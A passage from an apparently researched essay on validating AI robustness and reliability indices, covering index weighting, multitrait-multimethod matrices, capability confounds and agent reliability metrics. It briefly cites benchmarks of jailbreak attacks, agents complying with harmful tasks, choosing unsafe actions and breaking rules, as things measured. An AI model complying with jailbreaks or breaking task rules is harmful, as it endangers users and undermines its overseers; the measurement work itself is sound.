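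All seven sets of weights put 63% to 93% of the total on correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency. Moving weight among these four changes little when a model that is ahead on one is usually ahead on all of them. Local coherence gets at most 35%, and its scores vary less. In the earlier version, the best and worst models were 0.096 apart on local coherence and 0.432 apart on correctness. Even at a weight of 35%, the local coherence difference would add only 0.03 to the gap between two models' index scores.

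The exception is the set for small devices, which gives efficiency a weight of 50%. Gemini overtakes DeepSeek there, and the weights show why:

- DeepSeek's lead of 0.045 in correctness, at a weight of 30%, is worth 0.0135.
- Its lead of 0.013 in robustness, at 10%, is worth 0.0013.
- Gemini's lead of 0.042 in efficiency, at 50%, is worth 0.021.

With the other three components included, Gemini is 0.005 ahead. Phi-2 also overtakes Qwen, by 0.001. Senol and colleagues didn't test whether such small differences are significant and warn against relying on them.

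Economists have studied the same effect in indices of countries. *Rank robustness of composite indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) found that some comparisons in the Human Development Index hold under any weights, while others are fragile. If one country is ahead on every component, no set of positive weights can put it behind. *Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2013) linked the number of comparisons that hold under any weights to how strongly the components are associated.

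Seven hand-picked sets of weights could also all happen to favour the same group of components. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) instead select the alternatives from an agreed range for each weight, similar to the 20% to 50% range applied earlier to Salla and colleagues' index.

### Distinct, noisy or short

Local coherence passes every test of overlap, and Senol and colleagues consider it the clearest distinct contribution to their index. A column of random numbers would also pass these tests, so to justify that claim they would also need evidence that local coherence measures something about the models.

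One check is whether the component ranks models similarly on different datasets. In the earlier version's scores, the average correlation between datasets is only 0.12 for local coherence, compared with 0.85 for correctness. The correlation for local coherence is −0.61 between MMLU and the researchers' own questions. The later correction seems to have changed local coherence very little, since Phi-2's score on StrategyQA only went from 0.971 to 0.974.

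If the four datasets are treated as four tests of the same property, the average score for local coherence has a reliability of about 0.34. Noise would then keep its correlation with correctness below about 0.57, even if the two properties were identical. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and scores may vary between datasets because coherence depends on the type of task rather than because of noise. If so, a single coherence score for each model would hide most of what the component measures.

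Like other self-contradiction scores, local coherence may also be higher for short answers, since every one-sentence reply gets a perfect 1. According to the documentation for *RQEval*, the researchers' software, limiting replies to fewer than 256 tokens inflates the score for this reason. The software also assigns a 1 if the classifier that detects contradictions is unavailable, so a technical failure can be mistaken for perfect coherence.

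The results on StrategyQA fit this suspicion. In the earlier version, DeepSeek was the most accurate model on these questions (0.812) and had the lowest coherence (0.826), while Phi-2 was the least accurate (0.488) and had the highest coherence (0.971). Across all seven models, correctness and coherence correlate at −0.91 on StrategyQA but at 0.43 on the researchers' own questions. The near-zero correlation over all the data therefore averages negative and positive relations, and doesn't show that the two are unrelated on any particular task.

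The negative correlation could arise because weaker models write shorter answers, or because the classifier raises more false alarms in long arguments. Senol and colleagues cite work in which scores from such classifiers correlated with human judgements at no more than 0.453. A designer can investigate both explanations by leaving out one-sentence replies, comparing models only on replies with the same number of steps, and checking a sample of the labels by hand. Inserting contradictions into some replies would test the score more directly, because a useful coherence score must fall when the reasoning gets worse.

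### Merging, dropping, reweighting or reporting separately

If one formula contains another, it is usually best to rewrite the first. Senol and colleagues could replace efficiency with the average number of tokens in a right answer, measured on the same scale for every model. This average would still depend on which questions each model got right, so it would be fairer to compare models only on questions they all answered correctly. They could also measure consistency by how often a model repeats the same wrong answer, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee.

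Merging is appropriate for components meant to measure the same property, such as two paraphrase tests. The designer averages their scores and gives the average one weight. Averaging also reduces noise, while dropping one of the components would not. Merging correctness, consistency and efficiency would be harder to justify, because a buyer may care about each for different reasons and the combined score would need a name that covers all three.

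Dropping a component makes sense if measuring it takes a lot of resources and the other components predict it well across many kinds of models. The designer should still measure it occasionally, since new training methods can weaken its correlation with the others. A component that fails the overlap test only because its scores are noisy needs more questions or a better grader before anyone can decide whether to drop it.

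Reweighting keeps all the components but limits how much a group of similar ones can count. Correctness, consistency and efficiency together make up 50% of Senol and colleagues' index when all six components are weighted equally. Treating them as one group would lower this to 25% and raise the other three components from 17% to 25% each. But that would give more influence to local coherence, which may be mostly noise, so it's important to check that a distinct component is reliable before increasing its weight.

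If two components overlap in the models tested so far but could lead to different decisions, the designer can leave one out of the total and report it beside the index. Accuracy is a natural candidate in a robustness index, because buyers usually know it already and reporting it separately lets them see whether a model is robust or merely accurate. Local coherence could also be left out of the total until its designers have tested it against answer length and human judgement.

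## Testing agreement with other measures of the same property

An unusual component of an index, such as Senol and colleagues' local coherence, may measure the property in its name or mostly noise. To find out which, the designer needs a second measure of the same property, obtained in a different way, because correlations within the index can't show this. The two measures should agree with each other and agree less with measures of other properties.

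### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this idea into a table that psychologists still use. They treat every test as a combination of a trait (the property it is supposed to measure) and a method, because both affect the score. To separate the two effects, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates each trait-method combination with every other.

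Suppose a designer measures perturbation stability and contradiction handling in 30 models. Each trait has one test with multiple-choice questions and one with free-text answers graded by a judge model. These are invented correlations, with the reliability of each test in brackets:

| | Stability, multiple choice | Contradictions, multiple choice | Stability, free text | Contradictions, free text |
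|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Contradictions, multiple choice | 0.45 | (0.87) | | |
| Stability, free text | 0.70 | 0.25 | (0.88) | |
| Contradictions, free text | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

- Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly and fairly strongly. Here they correlate at 0.70 and 0.65.
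- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods (0.30 and 0.25).
- They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method (0.45 and 0.50).
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. This needs at least three traits, so the designer would have to add one, such as verifiability.

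The first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three are evidence of discriminant validity. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio summarises similar correlations in one number, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

A simple model gives the size of that effect. Suppose each standardised score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and noise, all unrelated to one another, and the two methods have nothing in common. Let t be the variance of the trait part, m the variance of the method part and φ the correlation between the traits. The expected correlations are:

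- same trait, different methods: t
- different traits, different methods: tφ
- different traits, same method: tφ + m

In the table, these three kinds of correlation average 0.675, 0.275 and 0.475. The method therefore accounts for 20% of the variance in a typical score (0.475 − 0.275 = 0.20), the trait for 67.5% and noise for the remaining 12.5%.

Even with 30 models, these figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.70 runs from 0.45 to 0.85, which includes the 0.50 it is supposed to exceed. The designer should resample the models and report an interval for each difference between correlations.

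Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, update the approach by using several indicators for every combination of trait and method, which lets them remove measurement error and test each criterion formally. They demonstrate it on 18,047 students. Thirty models are too few for such an analysis, but the designer of an index that size can still correct the correlations for unreliability and check whether the conclusions change.

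### A matrix that counts against the index

The same four tests could have produced these correlations instead:

| | Stability, multiple choice | Contradictions, multiple choice | Stability, free text | Contradictions, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Contradictions, multiple choice | 0.80 | (0.87) | | |
| Stability, free text | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.88) | |
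| Contradictions, free text | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | (0.85) |

Measures of the same trait correlate at only 0.35 and 0.30, and with 30 models neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Measures of different traits that use the same method correlate at 0.80 and 0.85. By the same calculation, the method now accounts for 55% of the variance and the trait for 32.5%.

An index that averaged the two multiple-choice components would have a standardized alpha of 0.89 in this matrix, compared with 0.62 in the first, so it would look better here to a designer who checked only internal consistency. But it would correlate at only 0.33 with the same index calculated from free text, compared with 0.64 in the first matrix. A buyer choosing a model to write reports would learn little from the multiple-choice index about how the model behaves in that job.

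Campbell and Fiske found many real matrices of this kind. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had probably based their ratings on a general impression of each child.

Tests can also fail because they correlate too highly with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske's example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching subtests of a general mental alertness test at 0.31 to 0.48. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

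### Matrices from language models

Measured matrices for robustness indices would need many models, several properties and several methods, but researchers have built smaller ones for other properties. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tests models that play human users with set personalities. It runs 360 tests, one for each combination of six personality facets, three pairs of methods and 20 pairings of an answering model with a way of constructing the persona.

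Measures of the same facet correlated at 0.73 on average, and 99% of these correlations were significantly above zero. Only 68% of the tests passed all three of the paper's criteria, and checking convergence alone would have missed almost all of the failures. But the rows in each combination are 75 personas, so the results describe differences between personas, not between models.

Low correlations between different traits mean little unless measures of the same trait agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two tools that infer psychological profiles from text. Their measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, and their measures of different traits had similarly low correlations. The paper concludes from the low correlations between different traits that neither tool systematically confuses them, but random numbers would also produce low correlations.

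Desai and colleagues found strong method effects in tests of social bias. A gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed more than two gender tests from different benchmarks. The opposite would be expected if the tests measured gender bias and racial bias separately. Model rankings on a multiple-choice refusal benchmark were also closer to those on other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those on refusal benchmarks graded by a judge model.

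They also propose checking a single benchmark by comparing its average absolute correlation with tests of the property in its name and with tests of a suspected alternative. For BBQ, a bias benchmark scored by accuracy, this average was 0.15 higher with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model could get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

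### Sorting nine metrics into a matrix

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a multitrait-multimethod framework based on geometry. They convert each answer into a point in a space where distance stands for difference in meaning or opinion. For political questions, the axes could be economic and social views. They then define nine metrics as distances, widths or proportions:

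| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Instability | Movement under paraphrase, an assigned persona, a longer conversation, another language, or step-by-step reasoning |
| Position and alignment | Distance from a reference answer; width of the range of answers |
| Coverage | Share of disputed topics on which the model can present both sides |
| Check on the judge | How often the judge changes its verdict after an irrelevant change |

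Their decomposition of an observed movement or width is

observed = trait + method + random error

This resembles the model used for the invented matrices, but a single observation can't be split into three unknown parts without correlations between several traits measured by several methods. Sakhawat and colleagues report no such correlations. The cells of their matrix contain only the names of metrics, so the framework is a proposal, and their claim that the three main groups are independent is untested.

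The framework also covers only tasks where meaning changes gradually as the wording changes. Sakhawat and colleagues exclude formal logic, arithmetic and computer code because replacing a plus sign with a minus sign barely changes the text but can completely change the result. An index based on mathematics problems therefore can't use it.

The language and reasoning metrics have the same denominator, paraphrase instability, which is the average distance of a model's answers from their centre when the question is reworded. The two metrics can therefore rise and fall together even if the effects they measure are unrelated. The numerator of the language metric is the average distance between languages. If two models both move 1.5 units between languages but have paraphrase instabilities of 0.5 and 1.0, their language scores are 3.0 and 1.5, so the model that is steadier under paraphrase looks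 twice as sensitive to language.

Sakhawat and colleagues treat paraphrasing as a method, which makes sense if the trait being measured is a model's political position. In a robustness index, sensitivity to paraphrasing is the trait, so the methods have to vary something else, such as the answer format or the grader. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about questionnaires, where some researchers treat a tendency to agree with every statement as a nuisance and others study it.

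### Agreement that comes from shared parts

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between measures that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measures that are as different as possible. Two indices that share questions, judges or formulas are close to the reliability end, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that either measures the property it is named after.

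Two indices can correlate highly just because they share components. Suppose each index averages three uncorrelated components with equal variance, and two of the three are the same columns of data. The indices will correlate at 0.67 even if the remaining two components are uncorrelated with each other. Before comparing such indices, a designer should remove the shared columns or measure them again on new questions.

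Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, reports correlations that are probably inflated in this way. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions and let them keep or withdraw each answer and bet on whether it was right. Cacioli calculated six indices of whether a model's expressed confidence is informative and described their convergent validity as strong.

The share of correct answers that a model withdraws correlates at 0.99 with the share of answers it withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models kept theirs. Both indices count withdrawals from the same session, and the two sets of answers probably overlap heavily, because models should mostly keep answers that are right.

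Cacioli acknowledges that another index overlaps algebraically with an outcome it predicts, and adds a check meant to avoid the problem. For each model, the check correlates the decision to keep an answer with whether the answer was right. The correlation averaged 0.18 for the 16 models that had passed according to the indices and −0.20 for the four that had failed.

This check is also partly circular. Under one rule, a model failed if it withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones, which necessarily makes the correlation between keeping an answer and being right negative. Three of the four failed models broke that rule, and none of the 16 that passed could have had a negative correlation.

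A better test would use different questions, answer formats and judges for the two measures. Changing one of these at a time would also show which one produces the agreement. Campbell and Fiske consider two clearly distinct methods enough to show convergence. Testing for discriminant validity is open-ended, because a measure that differs from the traits in the matrix may still duplicate one that the designer left out.

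### Predicting errors

Success at predicting something that the designer didn't use to build an index is also a reason to trust it. Kearns argues that benchmarks with both convergent and discriminant validity help researchers predict how a model will do on new, related tasks. The most direct way to test this is to use the index to predict how models will do on such tasks, then compare the predictions with the results.

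*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents by predictive validity, defined as the correlation between ranks on the original test and ranks on new data. It draws on a competition in which 149 teams' agents maintained industrial equipment. Public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 over 20 entries in the planning track and at −0.13 over 13 entries in the execution track. The execution result is nearly uninformative because its interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

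They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty:

- Hold back a random part of the benchmark and predict the ranks on it.
- Rank the agents on some types of equipment and predict their ranks on another type.
- Reword the tasks, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, and predict the ranks on the altered tasks.

Patel and colleagues consider their case supported only if, among other conditions, the correlation is below 0.85 on at least two of these tests. Noise alone could produce correlations that low. If both rankings had a reliability of 0.80, they would correlate at only about 0.80 even if they measured exactly the same ability. The threshold should therefore apply to correlations corrected for noise.

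The designer of a robustness index could calculate it from models' results on questions with typos and synonym swaps, then use it, without changing the formula, to predict each model's errors on back-translated questions. Repeating the test a year later with newly written questions would show whether the index still works on material that couldn't have been in the models' original training data. In both tests, the index should predict errors better than accuracy on unaltered questions does, because buyers already have that accuracy figure.

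Errors in everyday use are the most relevant outcome but the hardest to compare across models. People may give their most difficult tasks to the model they trust most, which would make that model look less reliable than it is. To avoid this, a company could assign requests to models at random and have people check a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Asking models to describe themselves is a poor substitute for observing them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared questionnaire scores with ratings of 2,500 responses to prompts that called for the behaviour in question, and found a gap between the two. Its judge models didn't rate models from their own provider, a precaution that index designers could copy.

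### Stable answers and correct answers

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether stability predicts correctness. They put a sentence on the same topic in front of each question without changing what it asked. For example, a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace began with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 with added sentences, and calculated

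cross-contextual consistency = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers

with the distance scaled from 0 to 1. The main experiment covered 16 models and six benchmarks. Another ten models took only one of the benchmarks, a set of high-school statistics questions.

Wu and colleagues compared their score with three alternatives: agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt (resampling), agreement across paraphrases, and the confidence that the model itself reported. The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one:

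| Benchmark | Cross-contextual consistency | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
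| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |

Cross-contextual consistency did best on all six, but it beat resampling by only 0.04 on average. On the statistics questions, resampling did better for four of the 16 models. Self-reported confidence did about as well as guessing throughout.

Paraphrasing did slightly worse than asking the same question again. Wu and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model sometimes changes a question's meaning. If so, a designer who relies on automatic paraphrases may be penalising models for changing their answers when the question has changed, and should check a sample of the paraphrases by hand.

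The added sentences could also have changed the task. On the statistics questions, Wu and colleagues found no consistent rise or fall in the number of correct answers across 26 models. This makes a general bias unlikely, but the sentences could have helped on some questions and hurt on others, leaving the totals about the same.

The formula can also give a perfect score to a model that is only guessing. A model that picks each of two options half the time, with or without the added sentence, produces the same distribution in both cases. Reporting agreement between repeated answers alongside the score would expose this.

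These results support using instability as a warning about individual answers. They don't establish that a model with higher average consistency will make fewer errors, which is what a ranking implies. Wu and colleagues also found a sizeable group of statistics questions on which models kept giving the same wrong answers.

### How often researchers check validity

*Measuring what Matters* gives an idea of how common such checks are. Its reviewers selected 2,189 papers by keyword from the 46,114 published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 and coded them with a shared questionnaire.

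| What the paper includes | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of the property it measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with benchmarks of similar properties | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The 53.4% includes papers that only argue for their validity, for instance that their tasks reflect what users want. A comparison with another benchmark needn't involve a correlation, so the share of papers with a real test of convergent validity is probably well below 35.2%. The figures are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

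It makes eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

1. Define the property.
2. Measure that property and nothing else.
3. Use a representative set of questions.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for test questions leaking into training data.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

The review found that 61.2% of the benchmarks defined their property as a composite, and it advises designers to measure each part separately. It also recommends testing whether models can follow the required answer format, and checking whether their errors correlate with something other than the intended property. The designer of a robustness index could test the format by giving models very easy questions that require the same kind of answer. A model that fails those has trouble with the format, and its low stability score may have little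 to do with rewording.

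## Testing whether the index only tracks general capability

An index can agree with other robustness tests and predict errors on new questions even if it doesn't measure robustness. More capable models do better on most tests, so a high score may only reflect general capability. A buyer could then get much the same ranking from an ordinary accuracy leaderboard.

### The capability-factor test

To test this explanation, the designer needs a measure of general capability from outside the index and a count of failures that went into neither score:

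1. Collect the models' scores on several benchmarks that share no questions with the index, and preferably no graders or answer formats.
2. Standardise each benchmark's scores and calculate their first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capability score.
3. Correlate the capability score with the index.
4. Count each model's failures on new tasks, and check whether adding the index to the capability score improves the prediction of those failures.

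Suppose a designer does this for 30 models. The index correlates with the failure rate at −0.70, capability correlates with the failure rate at −0.75, and the index correlates with capability at 0.85. The index looks useful on its own, because it accounts for 49% of the variance in failure rates. But capability alone accounts for 56%, and both together account for only 58%. The partial correlation between the index and failures, holding capability constant, is

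[−0.70 − (0.85 × −0.75)] / √[(1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.75²)] = −0.0625 / 0.348 ≈ −0.18

Its 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.20, so the index may add nothing.

The correlation of 0.85 doesn't by itself show that the index only tracks general capability. If the index had correlated with failures at −0.80 instead of −0.70, the partial correlation would be −0.47, and a designer who stopped at the third step would have rejected a useful index.

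The result is also sensitive to noise in the capability score. If that score has a reliability of 0.90, correcting its two correlations for noise changes the partial correlation from −0.18 to about 0.03. The index's small contribution could therefore come from noise in the capability score.

### Safetywashing and later results

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the first three steps to tests of AI safety in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. In their main analysis, they studied 26 chat models and built the capability score from 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the models' ranks instead of their scores, and treated values below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks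 correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

The results for robustness depended on the type of test:

| Test | What the test uses | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Sentence pairs chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word-level attacks on such tasks | 0.458 |
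| GCG | Forbidden requests with an automatically generated suffix | −0.284 |
| Human jailbreaks | Forbidden requests in prompts that people wrote to evade refusals | −0.314 |
| TAP | Forbidden requests that another model keeps rewording | −0.428 |

The first three tests score accuracy on difficult or altered text, so a model that is good at the underlying tasks has an advantage. Scores on the unaltered tasks behind AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ correlated with capability at 0.617, almost the same as scores on AdvGLUE itself. On the last three tests, more capable models resisted attacks somewhat less well, possibly because weaker models often can't produce a harmful answer good enough to count as a successful attack.

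Combining the two types of test could hide how each relates to capability. Suppose an index averages AdvGLUE and TAP with equal influence, and the two are related only through capability. The index would correlate with capability at 0.19, even though AdvGLUE correlates at 0.655 and TAP at −0.428. The designer should therefore test both the index and each of its components against capability.

Ren and colleagues also found that how closely calibration correlates with accuracy depends on the formula used to measure calibration. On MMLU, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while performance on root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.201. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It equals the squared calibration error plus a term that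 shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

For example, suppose two models are perfectly calibrated and each gives all its own answers the same confidence. A model with 90% accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.09, and one with 60% accuracy would have a score of 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

The 2024 correlations may not hold for current models. The chat models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability, but say that a low correlation doesn't prove the test is good.

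In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show how much these correlations can change as researchers add models. They ran up to 22 models from nine developers on four tests of agent safety, and measured capability as the average of scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one of the safety tests, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of safe records that models correctly recognised fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20.

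An apparent trade-off between two tests also disappeared when more models were included. Across seven models, R-Judge's score for recognising safe records had a correlation of −0.64 with AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse to carry out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of random seven-model subsets, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

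Wang and colleagues also carried out the fourth step. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer service tasks. After controlling for capability, none of the three safety tests with enough models significantly predicted success. But the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or higher, so it could easily have missed a useful relation.

AgentHarm did predict resistance to jailbreak prompts after the same adjustment, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models and an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence of convergence on that behaviour, not of general safety.

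A system can also score high on a benchmark without having either general capability or the property the benchmark is named for. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Testing an index on such simple strategies takes much less work than adding more models.

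*PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between models' tendency to choose unsafe actions and their LMArena ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Those ratings are an imperfect measure of capability, since they correlated at 0.621 with Ren and colleagues' capability score. Several objective benchmarks would give a stronger test.

### Separating capability from model size

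A capability score may itself mostly reflect the number of parameters in a model. Kearns tested this on 4,395 open models, using 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard that cover skills such as logic, counting objects and recognising sarcasm. Scores on the subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64 with each other, and still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

The usual factor model has the same form as the one behind McDonald's omega, but with several common factors, which Kearns treats as capabilities. Larger models do better on almost every subtask, and because the usual factor model has no separate term for size, its largest factor includes much of the effect of size. When Kearns fitted five factors, the largest explained 72% of the variance the subtasks shared and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. A curve based on model size explained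 47% of that factor's variance.

Kearns's "structured capabilities model" makes two changes. First, it lets size affect each capability:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Second, it uses an S-shaped curve to relate capabilities to scores, because scores level off near 100% and near the rate expected from guessing. Kearns does this by transforming each score before the analysis. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, the formula is

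transformed score = log[(score − chance) / (1 − score)]

On a task with two options, a score of 75% becomes 0 and a score of 95% becomes about 2.2. The transformation spreads out scores near the top, where a gain of one percentage point may require a large improvement in the model.

The three largest factors in the structured model explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor in the ordinary model was an illusion produced by size. But Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation and no size term, which gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the more even split comes mainly from the transformation. The new factors also remain related to size, which explains 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance.

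The evidence that the size term improves the model is mixed. Two statistics that balance fit against complexity are better with it, while several other measures of fit are slightly better without it. Kearns also left out each subtask in turn and used the capabilities estimated from the others to predict its highest scores. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model's gain over principal components wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one subtask, Temporal sequences, accounted for 70% of it.

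Controlling for model size instead of capability would leave much of the capability effect in the index, because size explains only 12% to 52% of the variance in individual subtasks. Many developers also don't publish their models' sizes. A capability score from benchmarks is more practical, provided the designer either uses ranks or transforms scores near the limits of the scale.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

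Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, designed their index specifically to measure something other than accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps of web browsing, file handling or calculation.
- τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

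They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also tested five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of the data and tools, and made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the record for broken rules and rated the severity of any errors.

The study calculates 12 metrics, and higher values are always better:

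| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar measures |
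| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / original accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats / original accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with paraphrases / original accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC, the chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure |
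| Predictability | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity in tasks with a broken rule |

For harm, only the most severe violation in each task counts, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

The researchers combine these metrics as follows:

- consistency = (outcome + average of the two action metrics + resources) / 3
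- robustness = (tool faults + environment + prompts) / 3
- predictability = the Brier metric alone
- overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

The Brier metric therefore makes up a third of the overall score, while outcome consistency and the robustness metrics make up a ninth each. Calibration and discrimination aren't counted separately in the total.

Safety has its own formula:

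safety = 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm)

If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score is 0.95. The researchers keep this score out of the overall average.

### Why reliability seemed to lag behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over about two years of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Among the separate metrics, calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and recent models broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency remained low, and some models still did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. On GAIA, models didn't become noticeably better at telling their likely successes from their likely failures.

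Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that large models may vary more because they can find several ways to solve a task. Agents were also more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them.

Part of the lag may come from the scales. Most models already scored near the maximum on tool faults and changed formats, so these metrics had little room to improve. Suppose an early model scores 0.97 on both and 0.85 on prompts. Its average could then rise by at most 0.07, while accuracy could rise from 30% to 80% over the same period.

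The fault test also appears to have been mild. The software starts a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the printed code it then makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see a fault in only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would see at least one fault in about 35% of tasks. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle frequent faults.

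Errors in the answer key can affect measured accuracy and reliability together. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and says so can be marked as failing and look overconfident. When the researchers compared all 50 τ-bench tasks with the 26 sound ones, both accuracy and predictability were better on the sound tasks. A designer should rule out such grading errors before interpreting a correlation between capability and predictability.

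### Are the reliability metrics independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, and they have a good argument that accuracy doesn't determine reliability. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always solves the same 60% of tasks, so its outcome consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A company could restrict the first agent to the tasks it can do, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

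However, accuracy does limit the possible values of outcome consistency, as it did for Senol and colleagues' consistency score. For an agent with accuracy a, the minimum is (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at both 5% and 95%. It is high at 5% because an agent that fails on almost every run also has consistent outcomes.

The next table compares outcome consistency with pass^k, a measure that *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses for the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. Each row assumes the same chance of success on every task:

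| Chance of success | Outcome consistency | Chance that all five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
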